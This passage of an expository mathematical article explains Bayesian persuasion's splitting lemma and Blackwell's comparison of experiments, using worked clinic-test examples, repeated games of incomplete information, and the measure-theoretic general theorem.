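in every state where μ(ω) is positive. The smallest of these ratios is the limit, and an experiment reaches it by merging everything else into one other signal. For the clinic's green belief, (0.8, 0.2, 0), the ratios are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for a cold and 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25 for influenza, so at most 62.5% of patients can get a green result with this meaning. At the limit, every patient with a cold gets green, along with half of those with influenza, and the doctor's belief about the rest is (0, 1/3, 2/3). On the triangle, this second belief is the point where a line from the green belief through the prior reaches the opposite edge. With two states, the limit is the bound p / q from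 the previous section.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, use a belief chosen in this way to measure how strongly people cling to their priors. In their model, a person with bias w forms a belief equal to w times the prior plus 1 − w times the correct posterior. Suppose the doctor, who starts at 0.25, treats a patient when the probability of illness exceeds 0.45, and the hospital wants to know whether the doctor's bias is above or below 0.2. A signal with a correct posterior of 0.5 would take a doctor with a bias of exactly 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45, the point of indifference. A doctor who treats after this signal has a bias of at most 0.2, and one who doesn't has a bias of at least 0.2. The hospital learns nothing from the other signal, so it should make the useful one as common as possible. The useful signal's probability can be at most 0.25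 / 0.5, or one half, so two patients are enough on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no procedure is faster, even one that changes the test from one patient to the next.

### States with prior probability zero

The formula divides by μ0(ω), so it is undefined for a state with prior probability zero. Every posterior must also give that state probability zero, because the posterior probabilities must average to the prior and none can be negative. On the triangle, a prior on an edge can only split into posteriors on the same edge.

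The experiment still needs a row for a state with prior probability zero, but any row will do. Suppose a doctor is certain that a patient does not have malaria. How often the test comes out positive for malaria patients has no effect on the doctor's calculations, because that probability is multiplied by a prior of zero. For someone who gives malaria some chance, though, the choice of row can make a positive result strong evidence for or against malaria, so two tests that look identical to the doctor may be very different experiments.

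### Why experiments have to randomise

In the clinic's test, a patient with influenza can get any of the three results. This is not specific to the example. Milchtaich calls an experiment *deterministic* if each state always leads to the same signal. For example, the daily average temperature is a deterministic signal of a complete hourly forecast, because the hourly temperatures determine the average. Someone who sees a deterministic signal learns only that the state is one of those that lead to it. Their posterior is the prior with all other states ruled out and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

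A deterministic experiment is therefore just a way of sorting the states into groups. Three states allow only five ways, so for the clinic there are only five distributions of posteriors without randomisation:

| Groups | Posteriors, with their probabilities |
|---|---|
| All three together | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with probability 1 |
| Cold; influenza or pneumonia | (1, 0, 0) with 0.5; (0, 0.5, 0.5) with 0.5 |
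| Influenza; cold or pneumonia | (0, 1, 0) with 0.25; (2/3, 0, 1/3) with 0.75 |
| Pneumonia; cold or influenza | (0, 0, 1) with 0.25; (2/3, 1/3, 0) with 0.75 |
| Each on its own | (1, 0, 0) with 0.5; (0, 1, 0) with 0.25; (0, 0, 1) with 0.25 |

With two states there are only two distributions, one from the useless test and one from the perfect test, and the 75/25 test cannot be produced. Bayes plausibility, by contrast, allows infinitely many distributions in either case.

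A deterministic experiment puts each state in one group, so no state has positive probability after two different signals. A distribution therefore needs randomisation if two of its posteriors give positive probability to the same state. The clinic's green and amber beliefs both give a cold positive probability, so some patients with a cold must get green and others amber. If no two posteriors share a state, the formula returns only zeros and ones, and the experiment is deterministic.

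Milchtaich describes two investors who think that two firms are equally likely to succeed, and an adviser who knows which one will. The adviser wants the investors to end up believing that one firm or the other has a 2/3 chance of success. By the formula, the adviser should name the successful firm with probability 0.5 × (2/3) / 0.5 = 2/3. The adviser can do this by rolling a die, naming the successful firm on four of its faces and the failing firm on the other two.

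In a medical test, differences between patients supply the randomness that a die would. Two people with the same disease may have different amounts of virus in the throat and so get different results, and the doctor knows only how often each result occurs. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) formalizes this by treating a random signal as a deterministic function of the state and a number r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the clinic's test, a patient with a cold gets green if r is at most 0.8 and amber otherwise. A patient with influenza gets green up to 0.4, amber from there to 0.6 and red above that. A patient with pneumonia gets amber up to 0.4 and red above it. The experiment thus sorts pairs of a state and a value of r into three groups, one for each result.

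The extra number is easy to overlook in models that define a signal as any random quantity on a fixed probability space. If only the state varies in that space, every signal is a function of the state, and signals can produce only the deterministic distributions. *Not Strassen's theorem* (2026) therefore assumes that the space is "rich" relative to the state, meaning that for every way a signal could depend on the state, the space contains a random quantity that depends on it in that way.

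Randomisation matters less when the state can take a continuum of values, such as a temperature. A deterministic rule can then divide even a very narrow range of temperatures among several signals, which has much the same effect as randomising. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) finds that, under certain regularity conditions, a sender who faces a continuous state never gains by randomising. Terstiege and Wasser report a similar contrast in their work on buyers, where the best experiments are deterministic if there are infinitely many states and random if there are finitely many.

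### The splitting lemma in repeated games

Game theorists call the result the *splitting lemma*, because the experiment splits the prior into several posteriors. It comes from work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in the 1960s, although David Blackwell had obtained a version for a uniform prior in 1951 while comparing experiments. Aumann and Maschler did this work, partly with Richard Stearns, for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann and Maschler, 1995), which collects their reports, traces them to the problem of gradual disarmament, in which neither side knew the other's arsenal, so neither could tell what an agreement was worth to it. According to *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019), a main theme was that American forces would reveal what they knew by acting on it, which could be disastrous in the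 long run.

For almost thirty years the reports circulated only as photocopies and references. Sorin, who reviewed the book, first saw their code numbers in 1978 and could not get three of them until a colleague shared copies. Sorin locates the splitting lemma in the first chapter, which covers games in which one player knows everything and the other knows only the prior. The corresponding 1966 report, reprinted in *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (Aumann, 2025), has separate sections on when a player cannot benefit in the long run from private information, when the player should disclose it, and when the player should disclose only part of it.

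Renault's (2018) encyclopedia entry *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* gives an example in which partial disclosure is best. The state is a or b with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. In every round, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right. Both then see the two choices, and player 2 owes player 1 the amount in the table, but player 2 does not see the amounts during the game. Both care about the average payment over a very long run of rounds.

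| | a: Left | a: Middle | a: Right | b: Left | b: Middle | b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1's choices reveal the state, player 2 can play Middle in state a and Left in state b and pay nothing. If player 1 ignores the state, player 2 can play Right, which costs 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0. Player 1 does better by choosing a row at random once and playing it in every round, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. Player 2's probability for state a then moves from 1/2 to 3/4 after Top or to 1/4 after Bottom. At 3/4, against Top, the expected payments for Left, Middle and Right are 3, 1 and 1, so player 2 pays at least 1 per round on average. The same holds after Bottom, with the payments for Left and Middle exchanged.

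Player 1's choice of row is an experiment about the state, and the splitting lemma determines which experiments are available. To move the belief in state a from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, player 1 must choose Top in state a with probability 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.75. In the general case, according to *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008), the player observes the state, draws a signal with the probability given by the formula, and then plays as planned for that signal. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) reports that game theorists usually interpret the lemma as a measure of how far an informed player can manipulate another's belief through a public announcement.

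A player with two rows can send only two different signals in one round, but can use several rounds to choose from more. Two rounds allow four sequences of rows, and three allow eight. Forges points out that these early choices don't affect a long-run average payoff, because they take up only a finite number of rounds. The same is true of any payoff that does not depend on what happens in a finite number of rounds. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied games with payoffs of this broader kind and showed that the formula for the most the informed player can guarantee still holds.

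As Renault notes, player 2 can work out these beliefs only by knowing player 1's strategy, just as the doctor has to know the test's error rates. Unlike a laboratory, though, player 1 has a stake in the result. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to an experiment before anyone knows the state. In the repeated game, player 1 already knows the state when drawing the signal and could secretly choose a different signal. Forges explains that in equilibrium, when the two players' interests are not directly opposed, any two signals player 1 sends in the same state must be worth the same to player 1 in that state, or the random choice would not be credible. The splitting lemma shows which beliefs a strategy would produce if player 1 followed it, but not whether player 1 would want to follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the two settings as mathematically analogous, partly because, they argue,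 a Nash equilibrium implicitly allows for commitment. Forges disputes that argument.

Even a sender who can commit may have fewer posteriors to choose from when its action is its only signal. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) considers an organisation that either remedies or dismisses each grievance and cannot disclose anything else about the case. Suppose that 60% of grievances are invalid, and the organisation wants outsiders to be 75% sure that a dismissed grievance was invalid and certain that a remedied one was valid. These beliefs average to the prior if it dismisses 80% of cases. By the formula, it should dismiss every invalid grievance and 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.4, or half, of the valid ones. It can produce any pair of beliefs that averages to the prior. But it cannot leave outsiders with different beliefs about two dismissed cases, because it can send no other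 signal with a dismissal.

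## What the distribution of posteriors keeps of an experiment

If we compute τ from an experiment and then use the formula to build an experiment from τ, we may not get back the original. The laboratory that grades its positives as strong or weak has a test with three signals, but the formula returns a test with only two, named "0.5" and "0.1", because both grades lead to the same belief. For a given prior, each Bayes plausible distribution therefore corresponds to a family of experiments, which differ in the names of their signals and in how finely they divide signals that lead to the same belief.

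Many authors ignore the difference between an experiment and the distribution of posteriors it produces. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), for example, uses one symbol for both and cites the central theorem as the justification. This is safe when one person learns from one experiment, since none of that person's decisions depend on the details of the experiment that the distribution leaves out.

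### Why only the beliefs matter

Let u(a, ω) be the payoff from action a in state ω. A person with belief μ who chooses the best action can expect

V(μ) = max_a Σ_ω μ(ω) u(a, ω).

Tamuz (2026) points out in *The Value and Cost of Information* that the signal affects V(μ) only by changing μ. Before the signal arrives, the expected payoff is the average of V over the possible posteriors, Σ_μ τ(μ) V(μ), which depends on the experiment π only through τ.

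Suppose a treatment is worth 11 units to an ill patient and does 9 units of harm to a healthy one. At a probability of illness μ, the doctor expects 11μ − 9(1 − μ) = 20μ − 9 from treating and 0 from not treating, so the doctor treats when μ is above 0.45. The 75/25 test gives a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.375 and 0.1 otherwise, so it is worth 0.375 × 1 = 0.375 units per patient. The graded test is also worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.075 × 1 = 0.375 units. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls two experiments informationally equivalent when they have the same distribution of posteriors.

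The laboratory could even leave out the result and print only the posterior. A doctor who reads "0.5" on the form, and knows how the laboratory calculated it, will believe the patient is ill with probability 0.5. Tamuz sets this as an exercise. It holds because half the patients with each result that leads to 0.5 are ill, so half are still ill when those results are pooled.

### Blackwell's standard experiment

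Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used the same idea to put all experiments into a common form. The paper has no prior. A statistician faces N possible states and wants to know which expected losses, one for each state, an experiment makes attainable. Blackwell replaced each signal s with a list of N numbers, one for each state:

p_ω(s) = π(s|ω) / Σ_ω′ π(s|ω′).

Dividing a signal's likelihood in each of the N states by the sum of those likelihoods gives the list of posterior probabilities under a uniform prior, since the equal priors of 1/N cancel in Bayes' rule. The *standard experiment* reports this list instead of the signal. The *standard measure* is the distribution of the list when all states are equally likely, so it is the distribution of posteriors τ at a uniform prior. Blackwell proved that an experiment and its standard experiment make the same losses attainable,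 whatever actions the statistician can choose from.

Standardizing the clinic's test means dividing the three probabilities of each result by their sum. The weight of the result is that sum divided by three.

| Result | Probability given cold, influenza, pneumonia | Sum | Standard posterior | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 1.2 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.4 |
| Amber | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 0.267 |
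| Red | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.333 |

The weighted posteriors average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as they must. Blackwell also noted the converse, that any probability measure on beliefs with mean (1/N, …, 1/N) is the standard measure of some experiment. In the finite case, that experiment sends the signal p in state ω with probability N τ(p) p_ω, which is the formula for building an experiment with μ0(ω) = 1/N. Blackwell's statement is therefore the central theorem for a uniform prior. According to QuantEcon, Kihlstrom's 1984 account of Blackwell's work builds the standard experiment in the same way from any fixed prior that gives every state a positive probability.

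### Changing the prior

The choice of prior matters little, because τ at one prior determines τ at every other. Suppose we know τ for a prior μ0 that gives every state a positive probability, and want to know what the same experiment does to someone with prior μ0′. The experiment produces the belief μ in state ω with probability τ(μ) μ(ω) / μ0(ω). Multiplying by the new prior gives the new joint probability of the belief and the state,

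τ(μ) × μ(ω) μ0′(ω) / μ0(ω).

Summing over the states gives the new probability of the signal. It is τ(μ) multiplied by

Σ_ω μ(ω) μ0′(ω) / μ0(ω),

and dividing by this sum gives the new posterior:

μ′(ω) = [μ(ω) μ0′(ω) / μ0(ω)] / Σ_ω′ [μ(ω′) μ0′(ω′) / μ0(ω′)].

If the prior in the 75/25 test changes from 0.25 to 0.5, the ratio of new to old prior is 2 for illness and 2/3 for health. The old posterior of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for illness and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 for health. The sum is 4/3, so the new posterior is 1 / (4/3) = 0.75 and its probability is 0.375 × 4/3 = 0.5. The old posterior of 0.1 gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for illness and 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for health. The sum is 0.8, so the new posterior is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and its probability is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A direct calculation from the error rates gives the same result.

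With two states, the calculation is quicker in odds. Changing the prior odds of illness from 1:3 to 1:1 triples them, so it also triples the posterior odds after every signal. Posterior odds of 1:1 become 3:1, and odds of 1:9 become 1:3.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) derives the formula for two people who disagree about the state but agree on how the experiment works. Because the formula does not contain π, either person's new belief can be calculated from the other's without knowing which experiment was run or its result. The hospital director, whose prior is 0.4, has twice the doctor's prior odds. If the director learns that the doctor now believes 0.5, the director's odds become 2 to 1, a belief of 2/3. The doctor expects a positive with probability 0.375, and multiplying this by 1.2, as in the formula, gives the director's 0.45. Alonso and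 Câmara conclude that disagreement does not enlarge the set of distributions an experiment can produce, because those available under different priors match up one to one.

The two priors must assign probability zero to the same states, because τ does not depend on how an experiment behaves in a state with prior probability zero.

### Which of two experiments is better

In the example above, the doctor's gain from a test depends on the treatment, so a different treatment might reverse the ranking of two tests. Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision. This comparison came from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who had described it to him privately. In their sense, experiment A is *more informative* than experiment B if every list of expected losses attainable with B is also attainable with A.

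Adding noise can only make an experiment worse. A *garbling* of an experiment π takes each signal s and replaces it with a signal s′ at random, with probabilities M(s′|s) that do not depend on the state:

π′(s′|ω) = Σ_s M(s′|s) π(s|ω).

A test that is positive for 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy detects more of the ill than the 75/25 test, but it is not better for any purpose, because anyone with the 75/25 test can imitate it by relabeling a random fifth of the negatives as positive. Among the ill, the share of positives becomes 75% plus a fifth of 25%, which is 80%. Among the healthy, it becomes 25% plus a fifth of 75%, which is 40%. The 80/40 test is therefore a garbling of the 75/25 test.

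Forgetting where a result came from is also a garbling. Suppose half of all samples go to a perfect laboratory and half to one that reports positive or negative on the toss of a coin. If the laboratory is not recorded, the result is positive for 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy, like the 75/25 test. A doctor who knows the laboratory reaches a posterior of 1 with probability 0.125, 0 with probability 0.375, and 0.25 the rest of the time. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* studies how much extra data is needed to make up for this loss. With two states and sources that never point the wrong way, a person who cannot see the sources needs, up to a constant factor, at most 1/ε times as many signals as a person who can, where ε measures how far the average source is from uninformative.

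Garbling an experiment averages its posteriors. At a prior of 0.25, the 80/40 test leads to a posterior of 0.4 or 0.1 with equal probability. Three quarters of its positives were also positive on the 75/25 test, where the posterior would have been 0.5, and the rest are relabeled negatives, where it would have been 0.1. The average is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. In the other direction, learning the original result splits the belief 0.4 into 0.5 and 0.1, just as an experiment splits a prior. A *mean-preserving spread* of a distribution is obtained by splitting some or all of its posteriors in this way, so that the new beliefs average to the posterior they came from.

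Blackwell's theorem connects these ideas. For finitely many states and signals, and a prior that gives every state a positive probability, the following statements about experiments A and B are equivalent:

- A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem.
- B is a garbling of A.
- A's distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of B's.
- A's distribution is larger in the *convex order*, which means that Σ τ_A(μ) f(μ) ≥ Σ τ_B(μ) f(μ) for every continuous convex function f.

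A function is convex if its value at an average of beliefs is at most the average of its values at those beliefs. Every V is convex, because someone who learns more before choosing can still take the action they would have taken without the extra information.

If experiment A is at least as useful as experiment B in every decision problem at one prior μ0 with no zeros, it is also at least as useful in every problem at any other prior μ0′. This is because a person with prior μ0′ and payoffs u(a, ω) ranks experiments in the same way as a person with prior μ0 and payoffs u(a, ω) μ0′(ω) / μ0(ω). Their expected payoffs are equal, since multiplying μ0(ω) by the extra factor gives μ0′(ω).

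### The proof

If B is a garbling of A, then A is at least as useful as B, because a person who sees a signal from A can add the noise that turns it into a signal from B and then do whatever they would have done after B.

Garbling also implies a spread. The noise does not depend on the state, so the belief after a signal s′ from B is a weighted average of the beliefs after A's signals. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the weight on the belief after s as P(s) M(s′|s) / P(s′), the probability that A's signal was s given that the garbled one is s′. A spread splits beliefs into others with the same average, which cannot lower the average of a convex function. Each V is convex, so A is at least as useful as B.

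The remaining step is to show that if A is at least as useful as B in every problem, then B is a garbling of A. For each problem, a person with A can find some way to do as well as with B, but that way might change from one problem to the next. The theorem needs a single garbling that works for all of them.

Liang's notes, following de Oliveira, assume that B is not a garbling of A and construct a problem in which B does better. Each experiment that uses B's signals can be written as a table of probabilities π(s|ω). The tables that garbling A can produce form a closed convex set, and B's table lies outside it. A plane therefore separates B's table from the set, which means there are numbers v(s, ω), one for each cell, such that Σ v(s, ω) π(s|ω) is larger for B's table than for any garbling of A.

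These numbers can serve as payoffs in a decision problem where all states are equally likely. The person must name one of B's signals and receives v(s, ω) for naming s in state ω. With B, the person can name the signal that came up. With A, any rule for choosing what to name, even a random one, is a garbling of A, so its expected payoff is strictly lower. Therefore A is less useful than B in this problem.

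Börgers gives an older proof, from a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick, that uses a game. One player chooses a decision problem and a rule for using B, and the other chooses a garbling of A to do as well as B. The equilibrium garbling does at least as well as B for every choice of problem and rule, so it must reproduce B exactly.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove the hard direction only for two states and wrote that the extension to more states was unsolved. Sherman pointed out that the finite case of the two-state result was already present, "somewhat disguised", in the 1934 book *Inequalities* by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof and extends the result to infinitely many outcomes. *On Experiments* (2025), which offers a streamlined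 proof, therefore calls the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

### Tests that cannot be ranked

Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. For example, one test is positive for every ill patient and half of the healthy ones. At a prior of 0.25, it produces a posterior of 0.4 with probability 0.625 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.375. We can compare it with the 75/25 test for two treatments. The harsh one is the treatment from before, which benefits the ill by 11 units and harms the healthy by 9. The mild one benefits the ill by 19 and harms the healthy by 1, so the doctor should give it whenever the probability of illness is above 0.05.

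| Test | Posteriors | Harsh treatment | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 80/40 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 75/25 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.375 | 4 |
| 100/50 | 0.4 and 0 | 0 | 4.375 |
| Perfect | 1 and 0 | 2.75 | 4.75 |

The 75/25 test is better for the harsh treatment because only it can raise the belief above 0.45. The 100/50 test is better for the mild treatment because only its negative results lower the belief enough to spare a patient the treatment. Neither test can therefore be a garbling of the other. The table also shows that an informative test may have no value for a particular decision. The 80/40 test is useless for both treatments, though it would help with one whose threshold lay between 0.1 and 0.4.

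No single number can replace the full comparison, because a number would rank every pair of experiments, and Blackwell's order leaves some pairs unranked. The posteriors of the 75/25 and 100/50 tests have the same variance, 0.0375. Shannon entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, falls by about 0.14 bits on average with the 75/25 test and 0.20 bits with the 100/50 test, yet the 75/25 test is better for deciding whether to give a harsh treatment. An experiment that is better in Blackwell's sense always reduces entropy at least as much on average, but a larger reduction doesn't guarantee a better experiment, as QuantEcon notes.

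For two states and tests with two results, Blackwell found that one test is at least as good as another exactly when the interval between its posteriors contains the interval between the other's. A test with posteriors 0.1 and 0.5 is therefore at least as good as one with posteriors 0.1 and 0.4. The intervals from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0 to 0.4 only overlap, so neither of those tests is at least as good as the other. The rule works because any belief inside an interval is a weighted average of its two ends, and the prior fixes the probability of each end.

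With more results, the rule fails because the posteriors no longer determine their weights. Suppose a test reveals the truth for 4% of patients and returns no result for the rest. Its posteriors, 0, 0.25 and 1, span the widest possible interval, but the test is worth only 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 for the harsh treatment, less than the 75/25 test. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) studies the weaker ranking based only on the convex hulls of the posteriors. It adds, citing Wu, that nested hulls imply Blackwell's ranking when the better experiment's posteriors are affinely independent, meaning none is a weighted average of the others, even if weights can be negative.

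For two states and any number of results, it is enough to check the functions max(t − μ, 0) for each threshold t between 0 and 1. The better test must have at least as high an average at every t. At t = 0.1, the average is 0 for the 75/25 test and 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.0375 for the 100/50 test. At t = 0.4, it is 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.1875 for the 75/25 test and 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15 for the 100/50 test. The order reverses, which confirms that neither test ranks above the other.

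Rankings are much rarer when there are three states. In Blackwell's example, restated with the clinic's illnesses, one test is positive for no patients with a cold, half of those with influenza and all of those with pneumonia. A second test is almost useless, since it is positive for 49%, 50% and 52% of them. Yet the second test is not a garbling of the first, because any garbling of the first has a rate for influenza halfway between the other two rates, and 50% is not halfway between 49% and 52%. There must therefore be a decision for which the second test is better, and one example is whether to bet on influenza at fair odds when the three illnesses are equally likely. The first test doesn't help because it leaves the probability of influenza at exactly 1/3 whatever the result. The second test moves the probability to 0.331 after a positive and 0.336 after a negative, so betting only after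 a negative makes a tiny profit on average.

Comparing experiments over a smaller class of decisions lets us rank more of them, but the rankings need not have an interpretation in terms of added noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that an order on distributions of posteriors can be interpreted both through decisions and through added noise exactly when it comes from a class of functions that is closed under taking the pointwise maximum of any two. So if the class includes the value functions of two decision problems, it must also include the value function of a person who can choose which of the two to face after seeing the signal.

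Repetition can also create a ranking. Liang's notes give an exercise in which the two states are equally likely and a person earns 1 for guessing the state correctly. One 75/25 test gives an expected payoff of 0.75, and so do two independent ones. After two results that agree, the belief is 0.9 or 0.1, but after two that disagree it is back at 0.5. A single 76/24 test earns 0.76 and beats the pair for this decision, but it can never produce a belief of 0.9, so the two options have no ranking. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) constructs examples on this pattern by garbling an experiment into two signals and then moving their posteriors slightly apart. It also proves a theorem, which Tamuz presents too, that implies a large enough number of pairs of 75/25 tests is better for every decision than the same number of 76/24 tests.

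Blackwell asked in 1951 whether an experiment that is better than another when both are performed twice must also be better when both are performed once. Stein found that it need not be. For some pairs of tests, such as the 75/25 and 100/50 tests, neither is better than the other however many times both are repeated. Only the 100/50 test can rule out illness, but n positives multiply the odds of illness by 3ⁿ for the 75/25 test and by only 2ⁿ for the 100/50 test.

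### Two tests on the same patient

The distribution of posteriors also omits how an experiment's signals relate to other information. The 80/40 test is a garbling of the 75/25 test, so a doctor who can have only one should choose the 75/25. But a doctor who already has the 75/25 result may still learn something from an 80/40 result.

If the laboratory produced the 80/40 result by relabeling some of the doctor's own negatives, it adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. But the same error rates could come from a separate test whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, given the patient's health. A positive on the 80/40 test would then double the odds of illness, so two positives would raise the doctor's belief from 0.25 to 2/3 instead of 0.5. Two negatives would lower it to 1/28, or about 0.036, instead of 0.1. Liang makes the same point with normally distributed measurement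 errors: a garbled signal could have been generated from the better one, but it need not have been.

Börgers accordingly distinguishes Blackwell's ranking from redundancy, where a person who has one experiment gains nothing from adding another. Liang describes a stronger order, due to Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, that takes the relation between signals into account. In this order A is better than B only if A together with any further signal is at least as informative as B together with that same signal. The 75/25 test fails this condition against an independent 80/40 test. If the further signal is the 75/25 result itself, a doctor who has the 75/25 test learns nothing new from it, while a doctor who has the 80/40 test ends up with both results.

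## Infinitely many states or signals, and posterior means

So far the states and signals have come from finite lists. But many unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or the value of a company, can take infinitely many values, and a signal can be a continuous measurement. The central theorem still holds in these cases, but the proof has to change because both formulas it uses would divide by zero.

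### Where the finite formulas fail

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The interval from 0.5 to 0.6 has a prior probability of 0.1, but each single value, such as 0.55, has a prior probability of zero. The formula for building an experiment divides by the prior probability of the state, so here it gives 0/0. With finitely many states we could leave out any state with prior probability zero, but doing so here would leave no states.

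Bayes' rule has the same problem with signals. If a signal is a reading with unlimited decimal places, each exact reading has a total probability of zero, and Bayes' rule divides by that total. We cannot ignore these signals, because one of them always occurs.

In simple cases, densities solve both problems. A density is a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of the interval. The coin's prior has density 1 everywhere on [0,1]. Suppose someone flips the coin once. The overall probability of heads is the average of θ, which is 1/2. Bayes' rule, with densities in place of the probabilities of states, gives the posterior density

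θ × 1 / (1/2) = 2θ after heads, and 2(1 − θ) after tails.

Each result has probability ½, so the average posterior density is ½ × 2θ + ½ × 2(1 − θ) = 1, which is the prior density at every θ. The formula for building an experiment also gives the coin we started with. To produce the posterior density 2θ half of the time, the signal "heads" must have probability ½ × 2θ / 1 = θ in state θ.

In a second example, a patient is ill or healthy with equal probability, and a hospital wants a test that leaves the doctor equally likely to hold any belief between 0 and 1 that the patient is ill. The average belief would be 1/2, which equals the prior, so this distribution of posteriors is Bayes plausible. The signal is a number μ between 0 and 1 that should lead to the belief μ. The distribution τ has density 1, so the formula gives the signal a density of 1 × μ / 0.5 = 2μ among the ill and 2(1 − μ) among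 the healthy. Both densities integrate to 1. The total density of the signal is ½ × 2μ + ½ × 2(1 − μ) = 1, and the posterior probability of illness is ½ × 2μ / 1 = μ. A signal of 0.9 is nine times as dense among the ill as among the healthy, so it moves even odds to 9 to 1.

The two examples have the same joint distribution, in which a number is uniform on [0,1] and a yes-or-no outcome is "yes" with probability equal to that number. In the coin example, the number is the state and the outcome is the signal. In the patient example, these roles are swapped.

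The second example has only two states but needs infinitely many signals. Such experiments also arise when several people compete to supply information. Terstiege and Wasser cite their own study of bidders who disclose information to an auctioneer to influence the design of the auction. Even with finitely many states, that game may have an equilibrium only if the bidders can use infinitely many signals.

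### Conditional distributions

Not every distribution has a density. For example, a prior might put half of its probability on the coin being exactly fair and spread the rest over the interval. Densities are even harder to use for distributions over beliefs about infinitely many states, because the space of such beliefs has no natural notion of length or area to define them with.

The general replacement for Bayes' rule is a *regular conditional distribution*. It avoids division by asking the posteriors to add up correctly over sets of signals. Write P(A × B) for the probability that the state lies in a set A and the signal lies in a set B, and σ̄ for the total probability distribution of the signals. A rule ρ that assigns a belief ρ(s, ·) to each signal s is a conditional distribution of the state given the signal if

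∫_B ρ(s, A) dσ̄(s) = P(A × B)

for every A and B. If B contains a single signal with positive probability, the equation reads P(s) ρ(s, A) = P(A × {s}), which is Bayes' rule. In the hospital's test, take the readings between 0.2 and 0.4. The integral of μ over this range is 0.06, and the probability that a patient is ill and has such a reading is ½ times the integral of 2μ, which is also 0.06.

The rule ρ must also be measurable, meaning that it varies with the signal regularly enough for the integral to be defined. A *Markov kernel* is a measurable rule that assigns a probability distribution to each point. An experiment is also a Markov kernel, since it assigns a distribution of signals to each state.

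A conditional distribution does not determine the belief after any one signal of probability zero. Changing the doctor's belief after a reading of exactly 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.99 would not affect any integral. Two conditional distributions for the same experiment can differ only on a set of signals whose total probability is zero, so both give the same distribution of posteriors. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) prove this in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*.

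### The general theorem

Terstiege and Wasser wrote their paper because they could find no published proof of the theorem for infinite states and signals, although economists regularly used it. They assume that the set of states Ω is *compact* and *metrizable*, and they allow any set of signals with the same two properties. A set is metrizable if some measure of distance describes which points are close together. It is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence converging to a point in the set. Finite sets and the interval [0,1] are both compact and metrizable. The real line is metrizable but not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

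The prior μ0 can be any probability distribution on Ω, and τ any probability distribution on the set of beliefs Δ(Ω). Bayes plausibility now says that

∫ μ(A) dτ(μ) = μ0(A) for every measurable set A of states.

The theorem says, as before, that some experiment produces τ if and only if τ is Bayes plausible.

To prove that every experiment produces a Bayes plausible distribution, combine the prior and the experiment into the joint distribution P. Let ρ be the conditional distribution of the state given the signal. The probability that τ gives to a set of beliefs is the total probability of the signals whose posteriors lie in that set. The average posterior probability of A is then

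∫ μ(A) dτ(μ) = ∫_S ρ(s, A) dσ̄(s) = P(A × S) = μ0(A).

The middle step applies the definition of a conditional distribution with B = S, the set of all signals. This definition already includes the cancellation that took a line of algebra in the finite proof.

For the converse, let τ be Bayes plausible and use the beliefs themselves as signals, so that S = Δ(Ω). As with the labeled hospital beds, draw the belief first and the state second. This gives the joint distribution

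P(A × B) = ∫_B μ(A) dτ(μ).

If B contains every belief, the right-hand side is the average posterior probability of A. By Bayes plausibility it equals μ0(A), so the state has the right prior distribution under P. Let the experiment σ be the conditional distribution, under P, of the belief given the state. Together with the prior, σ reproduces P, and under P the belief μ satisfies the definition of the posterior after the signal μ. The experiment therefore produces τ.

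The proof uses both the compactness and the metrizability of Ω. Because Ω is metrizable, the probability μ(A) varies measurably with μ, so the integrals over beliefs are well defined. Because Ω is both compact and metrizable, a conditional distribution of the state given the signal exists, though one may not exist for badly behaved sets of states. Δ(Ω) inherits both properties, so the set of beliefs is an admissible set of signals, and a conditional distribution of the belief given the state also exists.

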